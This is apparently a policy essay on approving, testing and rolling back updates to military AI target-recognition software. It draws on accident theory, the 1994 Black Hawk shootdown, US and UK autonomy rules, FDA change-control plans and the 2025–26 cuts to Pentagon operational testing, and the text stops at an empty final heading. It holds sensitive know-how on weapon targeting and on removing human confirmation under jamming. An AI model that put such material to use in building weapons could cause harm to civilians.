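Scholars of accidents have argued about this for forty years. Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He concluded that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and may not be able to see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, leaving little time to intervene.

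Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of organisation, so an organisation can't fully meet both needs. People on the spot must be free to work out what is happening when a problem is complex, but tight coupling requires prepared responses that everyone carries out without discussion.

A single drone with a recognition module is only loosely coupled to other systems, since the pilot can turn away. It becomes part of a tightly coupled system if it sends its target marks straight to other weapons, or if hundreds of drones receive the same new version overnight. Frequent updates tighten the coupling further by leaving less time for somebody to notice a fault.

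The high-reliability school replied that some organisations run hazardous systems with remarkably few accidents. Its researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power companies. They found that these organisations have leaders who put safety first, keep backup people and equipment, train constantly, and let whoever knows most about a problem deal with it. In a story the school often tells, a sailor on the carrier USS Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted the ship's aircraft to land bases until they found the tool, and the sailor received a formal commendation the next day. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes a passage in which the political scientist Scott Sagan says these researchers think a well-designed organisation can make up for human weaknesses, and do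 not assume that people are perfectly rational.

Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), compared the two theories using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. The absence of accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the high-reliability school, but the archives contained a series of near-catastrophes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba. The Air Force had hurriedly turned the radar towards Cuba as an extra safeguard, and it produced a false alarm when somebody loaded a training tape that simulated an attack just as a satellite came into view. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, partly because organisations were reluctant to admit their errors and learn from them.

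Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow gives no accident rate, so a long safe period can always mean that the accident has yet to happen. High-reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to know whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the school's findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Applying them to AI is particularly difficult because two of the school's founders, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, described organisations whose staff knew almost everything technical about their work, and nobody knows a retrained model that well.

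### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) records that all 26 people on board died. A radar aircraft was directing the fighters as they enforced a no-fly zone, and their pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the day's flight orders contained no details of the helicopter flight, so the controller passed none on. The fighter pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the area.

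In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the accident to "practical drift", the gradual departure of what people do from written procedure. The planners had written rules for a day when every aircraft would depend on every other, but on most days the aircraft did not. The helicopter crews got used to entering the zone before fighters had searched it. They also stayed on a different radio channel from the fighters and transmitted an identification code that was wrong inside the zone.

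Each of these habits was convenient or harmless for the people who had it, and the operation ran for three years without such an accident. The fighter pilots assumed that everyone else was following the rules. When the two groups finally depended on each other, they had only minutes to discover that their habits were incompatible.

Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, attribute the same shootdown to inadequate control at each level of the organisation. Their account is a useful addition because it implies that a headquarters could have looked for drift by comparing practice with the rules. Snook's explanation rests on one accident, which can't show how dangerous drift generally is, because units everywhere depart from written procedure, usually without killing anyone.

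Drift could easily affect the vehicle module. Suppose a brigade's own vehicles never use a certain road at night, so its crews stop checking the vehicles marked there and treat them all as hostile. This works for months, until the neighbouring brigade starts sending ambulances along the road. The model has not changed and both brigades' habits made sense, but the system is now outside its intended behaviour. Each update also gives crews a reason to adjust their habits, while the written procedure may still describe an older version of the model.

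### Where the two literatures agree and conflict

Both groups of scholars value honest assessment and fast reporting. Hunzeker's analysts have to be able to tell the high command that a favoured tactic is failing, and the sailor who lost the tool had to expect thanks instead of punishment for reporting it. An organisation can use the same channels to adapt and to stay safe, as long as it asks about mistakes as well as successes.

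Adaptation and safety conflict over how much freedom local units should have. FalconView exists because officers ignored the official program's protests and used software the program considered unsafe. The Black Hawk crews also followed local practices instead of official ones. People in either case could have described their actions as sensible adaptation, and only the results differed.

One reason is that the risk grows with the number of units that have to work together. Local practices can clash between any two units, and n units form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five brigades form 10 pairs and twenty form 190. A unit can test its own new practice fairly well, but it cannot test it against 19 neighbours that are also changing theirs. FalconView carried less of this risk because a squadron could plan its flights with the new program without affecting how other squadrons flew.

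According to a reader's comment below Filipoff's interview, the US Air Force and US Navy both had very high accident rates with their new jets in the 1950s. The Air Force quickly imposed standard flying procedures. The Navy, which was more decentralised, resisted them until 1961, and its accident rate rose to more than four times that of the Air Force. An online comment is weak evidence, and the Navy also had to land its jets on ships, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that uniform procedures can reduce accidents when a new technology arrives quickly.

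Hunzeker and the high-reliability school reach a similar compromise, in which the centre gives everyone the same training and people at the front are free to decide. This works because people who have learned the same methods can predict what others will do. The freedom is mostly over how to apply a method, so a sailor on a carrier, for example, can stop a landing but can't rewrite the landing procedure.

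For the vehicle module, this would mean that any crew could reject a mark, restrict the module's use or switch it off without asking permission. Changing the model itself would require approval from outside the unit. As FalconView's history shows, some good ideas would then be adopted later or never. A slow approval process would also encourage people to disguise their changes.

### Five predictions about updated AI

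These theories are based on tactics and equipment. Lindsay points out that the main theories of military innovation were developed from the study of tanks, aircraft carriers and nuclear missiles. Even FalconView was ordinary code that its programmers could read, unlike the parameters of a retrained model. The predictions below therefore extend the theories beyond their evidence, and each comes with an observation that would count against it.

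A fair test needs to measure both how long each force or brigade's adaptation cycle takes and how often the unit makes serious errors, as counted by people outside it. Cycle time alone would make reckless units look like good adapters, and a unit that never updated anything might look safe if only its errors were counted.

1. **Independent analysts.** Forces whose analysts can report bad results directly to the top will find regressions sooner after a release. It would count against this if such forces took just as long, or if crews' complaints uncovered nearly all the regressions first. This follows from Hunzeker, with the added condition that the analysts also look for false marks.

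2. **A register of local changes.** Units that may modify their software, but must register each change with a permanent engineering team, will adapt nearly as fast as units with complete freedom and have fewer serious errors. The prediction fails if registered changes cause as many errors as unregistered ones, or if registration takes so long that units hide their changes. Lindsay's history makes the second outcome quite plausible.

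3. **Joint training on new versions.** Where neighbouring units train together after updates, their practice will stay closer to the written procedure, and fewer accidents will occur at the boundaries between units. Snook's theory would lose support if inspections found that practice drifted just as far, or if accidents were no more common at the boundaries than inside a single unit.

4. **Growing tasks and shrinking resources.** A force that gives its AI more to do while cutting testers or training will approve updates on weaker evidence and lose more when one fails. Kuo's argument would look doubtful if forces under both pressures tested as thoroughly as others, and if their crews kept up the older skills equally well.

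5. **Slack between releases.** Forces that release each version in stages, with a pause after each stage, will have smaller accidents than forces that update everyone at once, even when both have a strong safety culture. If a force with such a culture updated everyone at once for years and did equally well, that would favour the high-reliability school over Perrow.

Comparing different armies would be a poor test of any of these, because armies differ in too many other ways. Comparing brigades within one army is better but can still mislead. Commanders under heavy attack may give their units more freedom, and those units also face more jamming and more decoys, so freedom could appear to cause errors that come from the fighting. The best opportunity would come when an army changes a rule, such as a registration requirement, in some brigades several months before the others. Researchers could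 then compare the early brigades before and after the change, and use the brigades still waiting to account for changes in the war.

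## Which changes need fresh approval, and who should give it?

Most updates can go out under advance approval, as long as somebody has listed the permitted changes and the tests that each must pass. A change to what a system may attack, where it may operate or who makes the final decision should get a new approval from outside the unit that wants it. American and British rules make roughly the same distinction. Neither specifies how large a change must be to need new approval, so the people running a programme often have to decide for themselves.

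### Three ways to approve updates

Under the strictest arrangement, a release authority approves every version. One office then knows what is in use, and the person who accepts the risk is not the one who urgently needs the update. The main drawback is that slow approval leaves less time for testing, so the approver has less evidence to go on. Testers of the vehicle module who have seven days in each two-week cycle can run 280 trials, enough to rule out error rates above about 1.1 per cent. If approval takes three of those days, they can run only 160 trials and can rule out only rates above 1.9 per cent.

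The number of versions is also a problem. A team with 20 small models for different cameras, each retrained every two weeks, would submit 520 versions a year, or ten a week. An official with that workload would probably begin to sign without reading. Units that could not wait would be tempted to hide their changes, like the officer who disguised a FalconView add-on as a Word document.

A release authority can instead approve a class of changes, such as retraining on new footage of the same vehicles, and set limits and tests for it. Developers can then release any update that stays within the limits and passes the tests, while the authority reviews the rest. Josh Wallin, who described the problems with DARPA's dogfighting software, raised a related concern at the same event. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he worried that the Pentagon could slow itself down by treating all AI alike,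 when a personnel program needs quite different tests from a weapon.

Approval by class works only if somebody can predict which changes will come up. Small permitted changes can also add up. Suppose the rule lets the share of civilian vehicles wrongly marked rise by one percentage point with each update. A module that starts at 2 per cent could reach 12 per cent after ten updates without breaking the rule. To prevent this, testers have to compare each version with the one the authority originally approved, as well as with the previous one.

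Letting units release their own updates is fastest. A brigade knows which nets the enemy put up this week, and a bad version stays within that brigade. But headquarters soon loses track of which versions are flying, and the brigade mostly sees the targets its module misses and seldom sees the civilian vehicles it wrongly marks. The US Air Force gives units less freedom with its electronic warfare data. A unit's commander can refuse an authorised file, sometimes with the help of the Mission Data Risk Matrix, but the unit cannot write its own.

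### When American rules call for a new review

The main U.S. rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters use. Both groups include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

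A modified version needs both approvals again if it differs substantially from the approved weapon in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to meet. The difference must also take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The need for fresh approval therefore depends heavily on how officials worded the earlier one. For example, retraining a weapon to find armoured vehicles under nets probably stays within scope if officials approved it to recognise armoured vehicles in general, but may not if they approved it only against the nets in use at the time. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", such as a number of new errors.

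The list sensibly includes countermeasures, because an enemy can push a weapon out of its approved conditions. But the rule covers modified versions, so it is unclear whether an unmodified weapon that meets a new kind of decoy needs a new review. The service that owns the weapon must still monitor whether changes in its surroundings call for more tests.

The vehicle module would not need senior review, however often its makers retrained it. Its operator confirms each target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. But an update could end the exemption. Under the directive, an operator who picks "a particular model of tank" has chosen a class of targets, not selected a target. If new software let the drone attack any tank of that model after losing contact with its pilot, it would become an autonomous weapon. Commanders in the field may not make such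 a change without the senior officials' approval.

Another exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. The Patriot accidents of 2003 show that exempt weapons can be dangerous, so the rules on retesting matter at least as much as those on senior review.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that those rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. After initial operational testing, testers must check that any further change has not degraded critical safety features. They must also check for new operating states. A drone's states, for example, might be searching, tracking and attacking. A new state requires extra tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

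This works better for ordinary code than for a learned model. A retrained module could search, track and attack in the same sequence as before but mistake farm lorries for military trucks. Testers who looked only for new states would miss this fault. The general check would catch it only if testers counted recognising civilian vehicles as a critical safety feature.

Under the directive, a weapon that needs senior review can also enter use only after tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Congress requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last.

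Little is public about how officials apply this. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 a senior official said the process had started but its details were classified. Outsiders therefore have no precedents showing what counts as a substantial difference.

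### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In mid-August, three weeks before the deadline, the U.S. Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version.

A yearly review would suit the pace of the technology better than the previous gap of more than ten years between versions. It is unclear whether the revision will loosen the triggers. The memorandum calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon began requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* takes that order to imply that the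 department would reassess its existing restraints.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the directive to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right. The 2023 text covers only weapons, so a force could replace the model that recommends targets to a dozen batteries without changing the launchers, and it might be unclear whether the directive applied.

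The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should stop a supplier from quietly replacing a model. But "material" is not among the eleven terms the memorandum defines, and officials who must meet the Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models will have a reason to interpret the word narrowly.

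### How Britain ranks risk

British policy starts from the risk of each use of AI, not from a definition of autonomy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires a rating that combines the impact and likelihood of harm. Higher ratings require more senior approvers, and a risky project can go to ministers even if it is cheap. AI that contributes to the use of physical force gets special attention.

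The rating reflects residual risk, meaning the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended. This is reasonable for a first approval but can mislead after an update. The vehicle module might get a moderate rating because an operator confirms every target. If a new version finds three times as many vehicles, the operator has a third of the time for each and may start confirming them without properly checking. The rating would then be out of date, even though an operator still confirms every target.

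A project must repeat its risk assessment when "material changes to scope or outputs" suggest that the overall risk has changed. This trigger is vaguer than the American one, but it applies to many more systems, including decision aids and semi-autonomous weapons. The policy is also more specific about testing. Testers must check old behaviour as well as new, using regression tests to make sure retraining has not caused forgetting. Users must take part in testing after retraining. Before a retrained model is reused, the risk owner must have adequate information about its known errors.

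Each main organisation in the ministry has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its projects have proper assurance. When developers hand a system over to an operational command, the command's officer must understand and accept the risk. The handover therefore has a named officer on each side, which does not appear to be the case under the Ukrainian arrangements for recognition modules.

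It is less clear who decides about later updates. The ministry considers its organisations too varied for one fixed set of roles, and leaves each officer to create suitable ones. An officer responsible for a whole service could not examine a new version every fortnight. Someone more junior would have to decide whether a change was material, and that person might well work for the project that made the change.

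### What the missing triggers would look like

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the same problem in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They worked out which plans and decisions the rules would require for a hypothetical program that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they did the same for a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

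Lugo and Davis rated the targeting program's guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. Only the guidance on testing was explicit. Guidance on managing the system after fielding was partial, because it set no clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining the model or authorising it again. Existing guidance was adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gap comes from the learned model rather than a general weakness in the software rules. They warn that a team may treat an important change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks the model needs.

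Even a rating of "partial" may be too generous, because Lugo and Davis give much of the credit for monitoring and update control to a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. That memorandum exempts national security systems, which would normally include a targeting program. But their list of principal documents omits Directive 3000.09, whose triggers would partly fill the gap for an autonomous weapon. One person made all the ratings, the program was fictional, and the analysis stopped at the planning phase. The analysis also predates the Pentagon's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

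Lugo and Davis recommend that every program write down its own triggers for retraining, rollback and renewed authorisation before development begins. For the vehicle module, operators already accept or reject each mark, so the number of rejections could serve as one trigger. Suppose the approved limit is 10 false marks in every 200. The plan could require a retest whenever operators reject at least 20 of 200 marks in a week. If the true rate of false marks stayed at 5 per cent, chance alone would trigger a retest less than once in 300 weeks. If the rate doubled, there would be about an even chance of a retest each week. This count would miss false marks that operators accepted, so the program would also need people to check a random sample of footage.

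### Testers inside the unit

John Shanahan has proposed letting qualified people in combat units test updates, which would move some of these decisions to those units. The testers would wear a special patch, like graduates of Top Gun or the Air Force Weapons School. Part of the training may already exist, as Air & Space Forces Magazine shows students of the Air Force Test Pilot School in a first course on testing AI, run with Stanford University.

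A tester in the unit would see new nets and decoys first and know how crews really use the module. The objection is that a unit under fire is a poor judge of its own update. Its commander wants something that works immediately, and the tester depends on that commander for promotion and perhaps for survival. Someone whose friends are dying because the old version misses tanks will not give much weight to the risk that the new one will later attack a farm lorry.

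The small number of trials also limits what the unit can establish. If a tester runs 40 trials in one day without a failure, the results rule out only error rates above about 7 per cent, however experienced and honest the tester is.

The proposal is more convincing if it limits what the unit tester decides. A central team could prepare the stored test images and set the pass marks, and the unit tester could run the new version on those images in minutes. The tester could then add a few flights in local conditions that the central team had not seen. If the version failed either test, the tester could reject it or restrict its use. If it passed both, the tester could release it to that unit, but only for changes on a list that someone outside the unit had approved. The tester should also report to a test organisation that decides the tester's postings and promotion. This would protect the tester's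 career, although it would not remove the pressure of serving beside the crews.

### Approval in advance for medical devices

US regulation of medical software offers a well-developed model for such a list. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes when it reviews the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress put this arrangement into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

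A plan first describes each intended change. The FDA advises manufacturers to list a limited number of specific changes that they can test, and to keep the device within its intended use. "Retrain the model on images from two more types of scanner" would be specific enough to assess, but "improve the model" would be too vague.

The plan then sets out a protocol for making the changes. It covers how the manufacturer will collect and separate its data, how it will retrain the model, which tests a new version must pass, and how it will distribute the update and inform users. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The plan ends with an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change. The assessment also considers how the changes affect one another, which addresses the problem of small changes adding up.

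The FDA approves the method, and the manufacturer tests each version itself. Armed forces that borrowed the idea would have to decide whether to trust arms manufacturers as much. They could reduce the need for trust by having an independent tester keep the test images and run the tests. A bigger difference is that enemies may change their appearance to defeat military software. Changes in a hospital's scanners and patients aren't meant to defeat the software, and a manufacturer can predict them much more easily than an army can predict its enemy's next move.

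### A list for the vehicle module

The module's approval covers military trucks and armoured vehicles, by day, over open country and within a kilometre, with an operator confirming each target. A release authority could use those limits to decide in advance which likely changes would need fresh approval.

| What happens | On the list? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy covers approved vehicle types with a new net | Yes | The new version must find them without marking more civilian vehicles than the originally approved version |
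| Drones get a different camera | Yes, for named cameras | Each camera needs its own test images and trials |
| Engineers change the radio code | Yes | The recognition model must still receive the same pictures |
| The enemy sets out better decoys | Yes, within limits | The new version must still find real vehicles that resemble the decoys |
| Developers switch to another supplier's vision model | No | Earlier trials say almost nothing about its errors |
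| The fighting moves into a town | No | The approval covers open country |
| The enemy carries troops in civilian vans | No | The set of targets would change |
| The enemy jams the link that operators use to confirm targets | No, if the answer is to remove the confirmation | A human control would disappear |

The list can cover most enemy moves that change how an approved target looks, but not moves that change what counts as a target or prevent a person from deciding. Vans are the hardest case for a model because a van full of soldiers may look exactly like a van full of families. Retraining cannot teach the module a difference that the camera does not record. Retraining it to mark vans would also require a new legal review, because vans are usually civilian vehicles.

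The temptation to remove human control is strongest under jamming, because when operators can no longer confirm targets, the quickest technical fix is to let the drone choose them. That change might take only a few lines of code and no retraining, and it would leave the module's error rate the same. If the list of changes exempt from fresh approval were based on the amount of code or on test scores, it would include this one. The list should therefore exclude any change to the human controls, whatever its size.

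An enemy that learned what was on the list could choose moves outside it, knowing the response would take longer. The force should keep the list secret and have an emergency approval route for anything not on it. The American waiver is a partial model because the notice to Congress must include a reason and a duration. An emergency approval for the module could likewise expire after two weeks and apply only to sectors without civilian traffic, so that a hurried decision would not become permanent by default.

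### Who may stop a version, and who may restart it

Stopping a version should require less authority than releasing it, because a mistaken release can endanger people in every sector where the version flies, while a crew that switches off a working module by mistake loses some hits. Crews will also notice some faults hours before anyone at headquarters can examine them.

The rules support stopping a system early but leave much of the command structure undefined. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions. Under the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, programs should establish procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that shows unintended behaviour. British policy requires a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds to come out of use until someone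 at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Neither the toolkit nor the British policy specifies who may withdraw a version from a whole force.

Rollback needs more care than switching off, because it puts another version into use, possibly one that the enemy has already beaten or whose test results have lapsed. A release authority can deal with this by approving a fallback together with each new version. This adds little work, because testers already need the old version's answers on the current images to find regressions. Testers also need records that link every version to its data, software and settings. Lugo and Davis found that American guidance does not clearly require such records, without which a program may be unable to return to a configuration known to be good.

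The level of authority should also depend on how many units a decision affects. A crew could switch off the module on its own drone, and a brigade could return its own stock to the approved fallback. A duty officer at the release authority, available at any hour, should decide whether to withdraw a version from every unit. Suppose each of 20 brigades could roll back the whole force, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in any two-week cycle. The chance of at least one mistaken withdrawal would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent per cycle. With local rollback, each mistake would affect only one brigade. The duty officer would still receive every report, and the same complaint from two brigades would be a good reason to act.

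Suppliers should also be able to report urgent faults, since they may discover them through their own laboratory work. Under the White House memorandum, however, the government must make sure that no company can disable a system troops depend on. This protects a force from losing a weapon during a battle, but it means that a supplier who finds an urgent fault has to persuade an official to act. The contract should name that official and include a telephone number.

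Restarting a stopped version should require as much authority as its original release. The crew or brigade that stopped it may not know whether anyone has found the cause, and will be under pressure to get the module back into service. The restart procedure also needs a separate test. In 2003, Patriot launchers were safe on standby until a tactical director ordered them back to ready, and one of them fired at once.

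## Can independent testing keep up with rapid deployment in the United States?

On the public evidence, independent testing is not keeping up. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has cut its independent test office by at least half, set a target of fielding new commercial AI models within 30 days of their release, and created a board that can waive many testing rules. Critics mostly accept that the old system was too slow for software. However, much of the delay came from security paperwork, while the Pentagon cut the staff who check whether weapons work.

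### The test office before and after May 2025

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after rifles jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office approves plans for operational tests, confirms that the tests took place and judges the results. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, the Pentagon cannot order most of a major weapon's production run until DOT&E has reported to Congress. The defence secretary may then go ahead despite a bad report, as happened with the F-35.

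On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to do only what the law required. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Everyone else was to receive notice within seven days, and contractor support was to end in the same week. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year and cited an internal review that had found redundant work. Members of Congress were still asking for the analysis behind the decision in August 2026, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

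Accounts of the cut range from half to three-quarters of the staff because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | Authorised civilian posts before the cut, including vacant ones | GAO, the congressional auditors |
| 106 | Authorised civilian posts that somebody held | GAO |
| 94 | Civilian and military staff in the office before the cut | Press report, May 2025 |
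| 82 | The civilians among those 94 | Press report, May 2025 |
| 45 | Staff the memo allowed: 30 civilians and 15 military | Hegseth's memo |
| 45 | Authorised civilian posts in January 2026, after a partial recovery | GAO |

The first two figures come from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), and the next two from Military Times (2025). The cut from 126 civilian posts to 30 is 76 per cent, and the cut from 94 people to 45 is 52 per cent. The difference between 106 and 82 civilians may be due to staff on loan from the armed services, since the memo sent such staff back.

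A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the civilian posts down by unit, but its May 2025 column accounts for only 89 of the 126. The other 37 may have belonged to directorates that the reorganisation abolished. The table also shows an uneven recovery. By January 2026, the cyber unit had 9 of its original 10 posts, while the land warfare unit had 5 of 19.

### What the auditors found

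The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. One of the gaps in expertise is in electronic warfare, according to Military Times (2026), which is a problem for any system whose enemy keeps changing its jamming. The officers also had trouble accessing test data for about two months, because the memo had stopped the work of the contractor that managed the data.

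DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight, so the cuts did not cause the whole fall. POGO's figures are 251 and 152 because it counts only programmes marked for operational testing, whereas the full list includes some that need only live-fire tests. The Army's new rifle lost operational oversight even though DOT&E had recently found it unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

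The remaining staff have more to do, even though the list is shorter. There were about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cut (265 ÷ 126) and about 3.8 by January 2026 (173 ÷ 45).

Many fast-moving projects were never on the list. The Pentagon has a purchasing route, called the middle tier of acquisition, for weapons it wants to prototype or field rapidly. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these projects, but in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Its officers fear that the armed services could use the route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

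GAO relied partly on interviews with the remaining staff, who would benefit from a larger office. It identified a risk but did not confirm any case in which a faulty weapon went undetected. Such a case would be hard to find, however, because the people who would have documented the fault have left.

The office presents the change as an improvement. In the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E's acting director, Carroll Quade, supports faster fielding and wants to greatly reduce the separation between manufacturers' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. Sharing data between the three would save time and reveal faults earlier, but it would also make the independent tester more dependent on data the developer chose to collect. Quade writes that the office has kept its objectivity and independence. This is now harder for outsiders to judge because, according to the letter from members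 of Congress, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026.

### Thirty days from release

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War treats military AI as a race. Hegseth tells the department that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding models with "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's digital and AI office must arrange for troops to have access to the latest models within 30 days of public release, and meeting this pace becomes a primary criterion for buying models. A supplier that needed 60 days would be at a disadvantage even if its models did better in tests. The strategy sets no matching schedule for testing.

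The strategy does list testing among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with security authorisations, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The board cannot waive DOT&E's oversight of large weapon programmes, because that oversight is required by law. AI models have much less protection, because the 2024 manual on testing AI and the directive on autonomous weapons are the department's own documents, and the board could presumably waive large parts of them. Congress must be notified of a waiver of the directive's senior review, but the strategy does not require the board to publish its other decisions.

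The required measurements also favour speed. Officials must track how fast projects deploy, how many people use each system and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission effect. They are not required to track error rates, so a tool that gives wrong answers quickly and persuasively could still score well on usage for some time.

### What the June memorandum added

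President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 extended the drive for faster adoption to the intelligence agencies, but it gives testing more prominence. The White House names assurance as one of the policy's four pillars and defines what it wants from AI systems. For example, a robust system must maintain its performance outside the conditions it was intended for. A recognition model needs something close to this when the enemy changes its camouflage.

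The memorandum gave the defence secretary and the intelligence director 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI to two White House officials. The methods were to be published only where appropriate, so the lack of a public document would not prove that they missed the deadline. A planned test range for AI depends on money from Congress. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not name an office to carry out the assurance work or direct funding to it. They also say the memorandum sets a one-month deadline for new models, but its public text contains no such figure. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy.

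Two former officials are more favourable to the memorandum, with reservations, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, but warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy. His main doubt is whether the Trump administration will do what it says about accountability.

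Nguyen also points out that the Biden policy sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the new policy keeps testing inside the national security agencies. This gives testers better access to secret data and realistic missions. However, agencies eager to use a model will also oversee its testers, unless those testers get the kind of independence that DOT&E has by law.

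### Security clearance and proof that a model works

The department has a good argument that waiting is dangerous too, because troops with outdated software may face an enemy with better software. Before a program can run on a government network, it needs an authority to operate, which certifies that it does not create an unacceptable security risk. Kane and Chaudhry report that getting one can take 12 to 18 months, and that no decision-maker surveyed in mid-2026 reported a time under six months. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, a model that spends a year in this process will be about four releases old when troops first use it.

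In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the department would rather buy some systems that fail than leave troops without systems that work. On this view, delay causes deaths, though nobody counts them as they would deaths from a faulty weapon. Air University quotes Hegseth as treating barriers in testing and authorisation as operational risks.

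Others partly agree with the diagnosis. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many barriers long overdue. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies did not consistently follow practices that help deliver weapons on time, such as involving testers early.

Critics reply that an authority to operate covers whether a program endangers the network, while a capability test checks whether the program does what its supplier promises, under which conditions, and how it fails. A secure model could still mistake farm lorries for missile launchers, and one that recognises every launcher could leak the results to an intruder.

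Security authorisation and capability testing are separate checks, so a force can speed up one without giving up the other. Suppose authorisation takes 12 months and a capability test takes one, for a total of 13. Dropping the test would save only one month. Cutting authorisation to one month and keeping the test would save 11, or 12 if both ran at the same time. Kane and Chaudhry propose roughly this approach, in which fast-changing models would get provisional security approval and continuous monitoring, but every model would still have to pass an independent capability test. Chaudhry's support for faster security approval is notable because Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

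The Pentagon may not have anybody to run such tests at the necessary scale. Its Responsible AI office began building clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon instead relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide.

Removing test requirements has not eliminated other causes of delay. The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. In September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, named computing power as one of the biggest constraints, because the department cannot train models on secret data in ordinary commercial data centres.

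### Maven's accuracy

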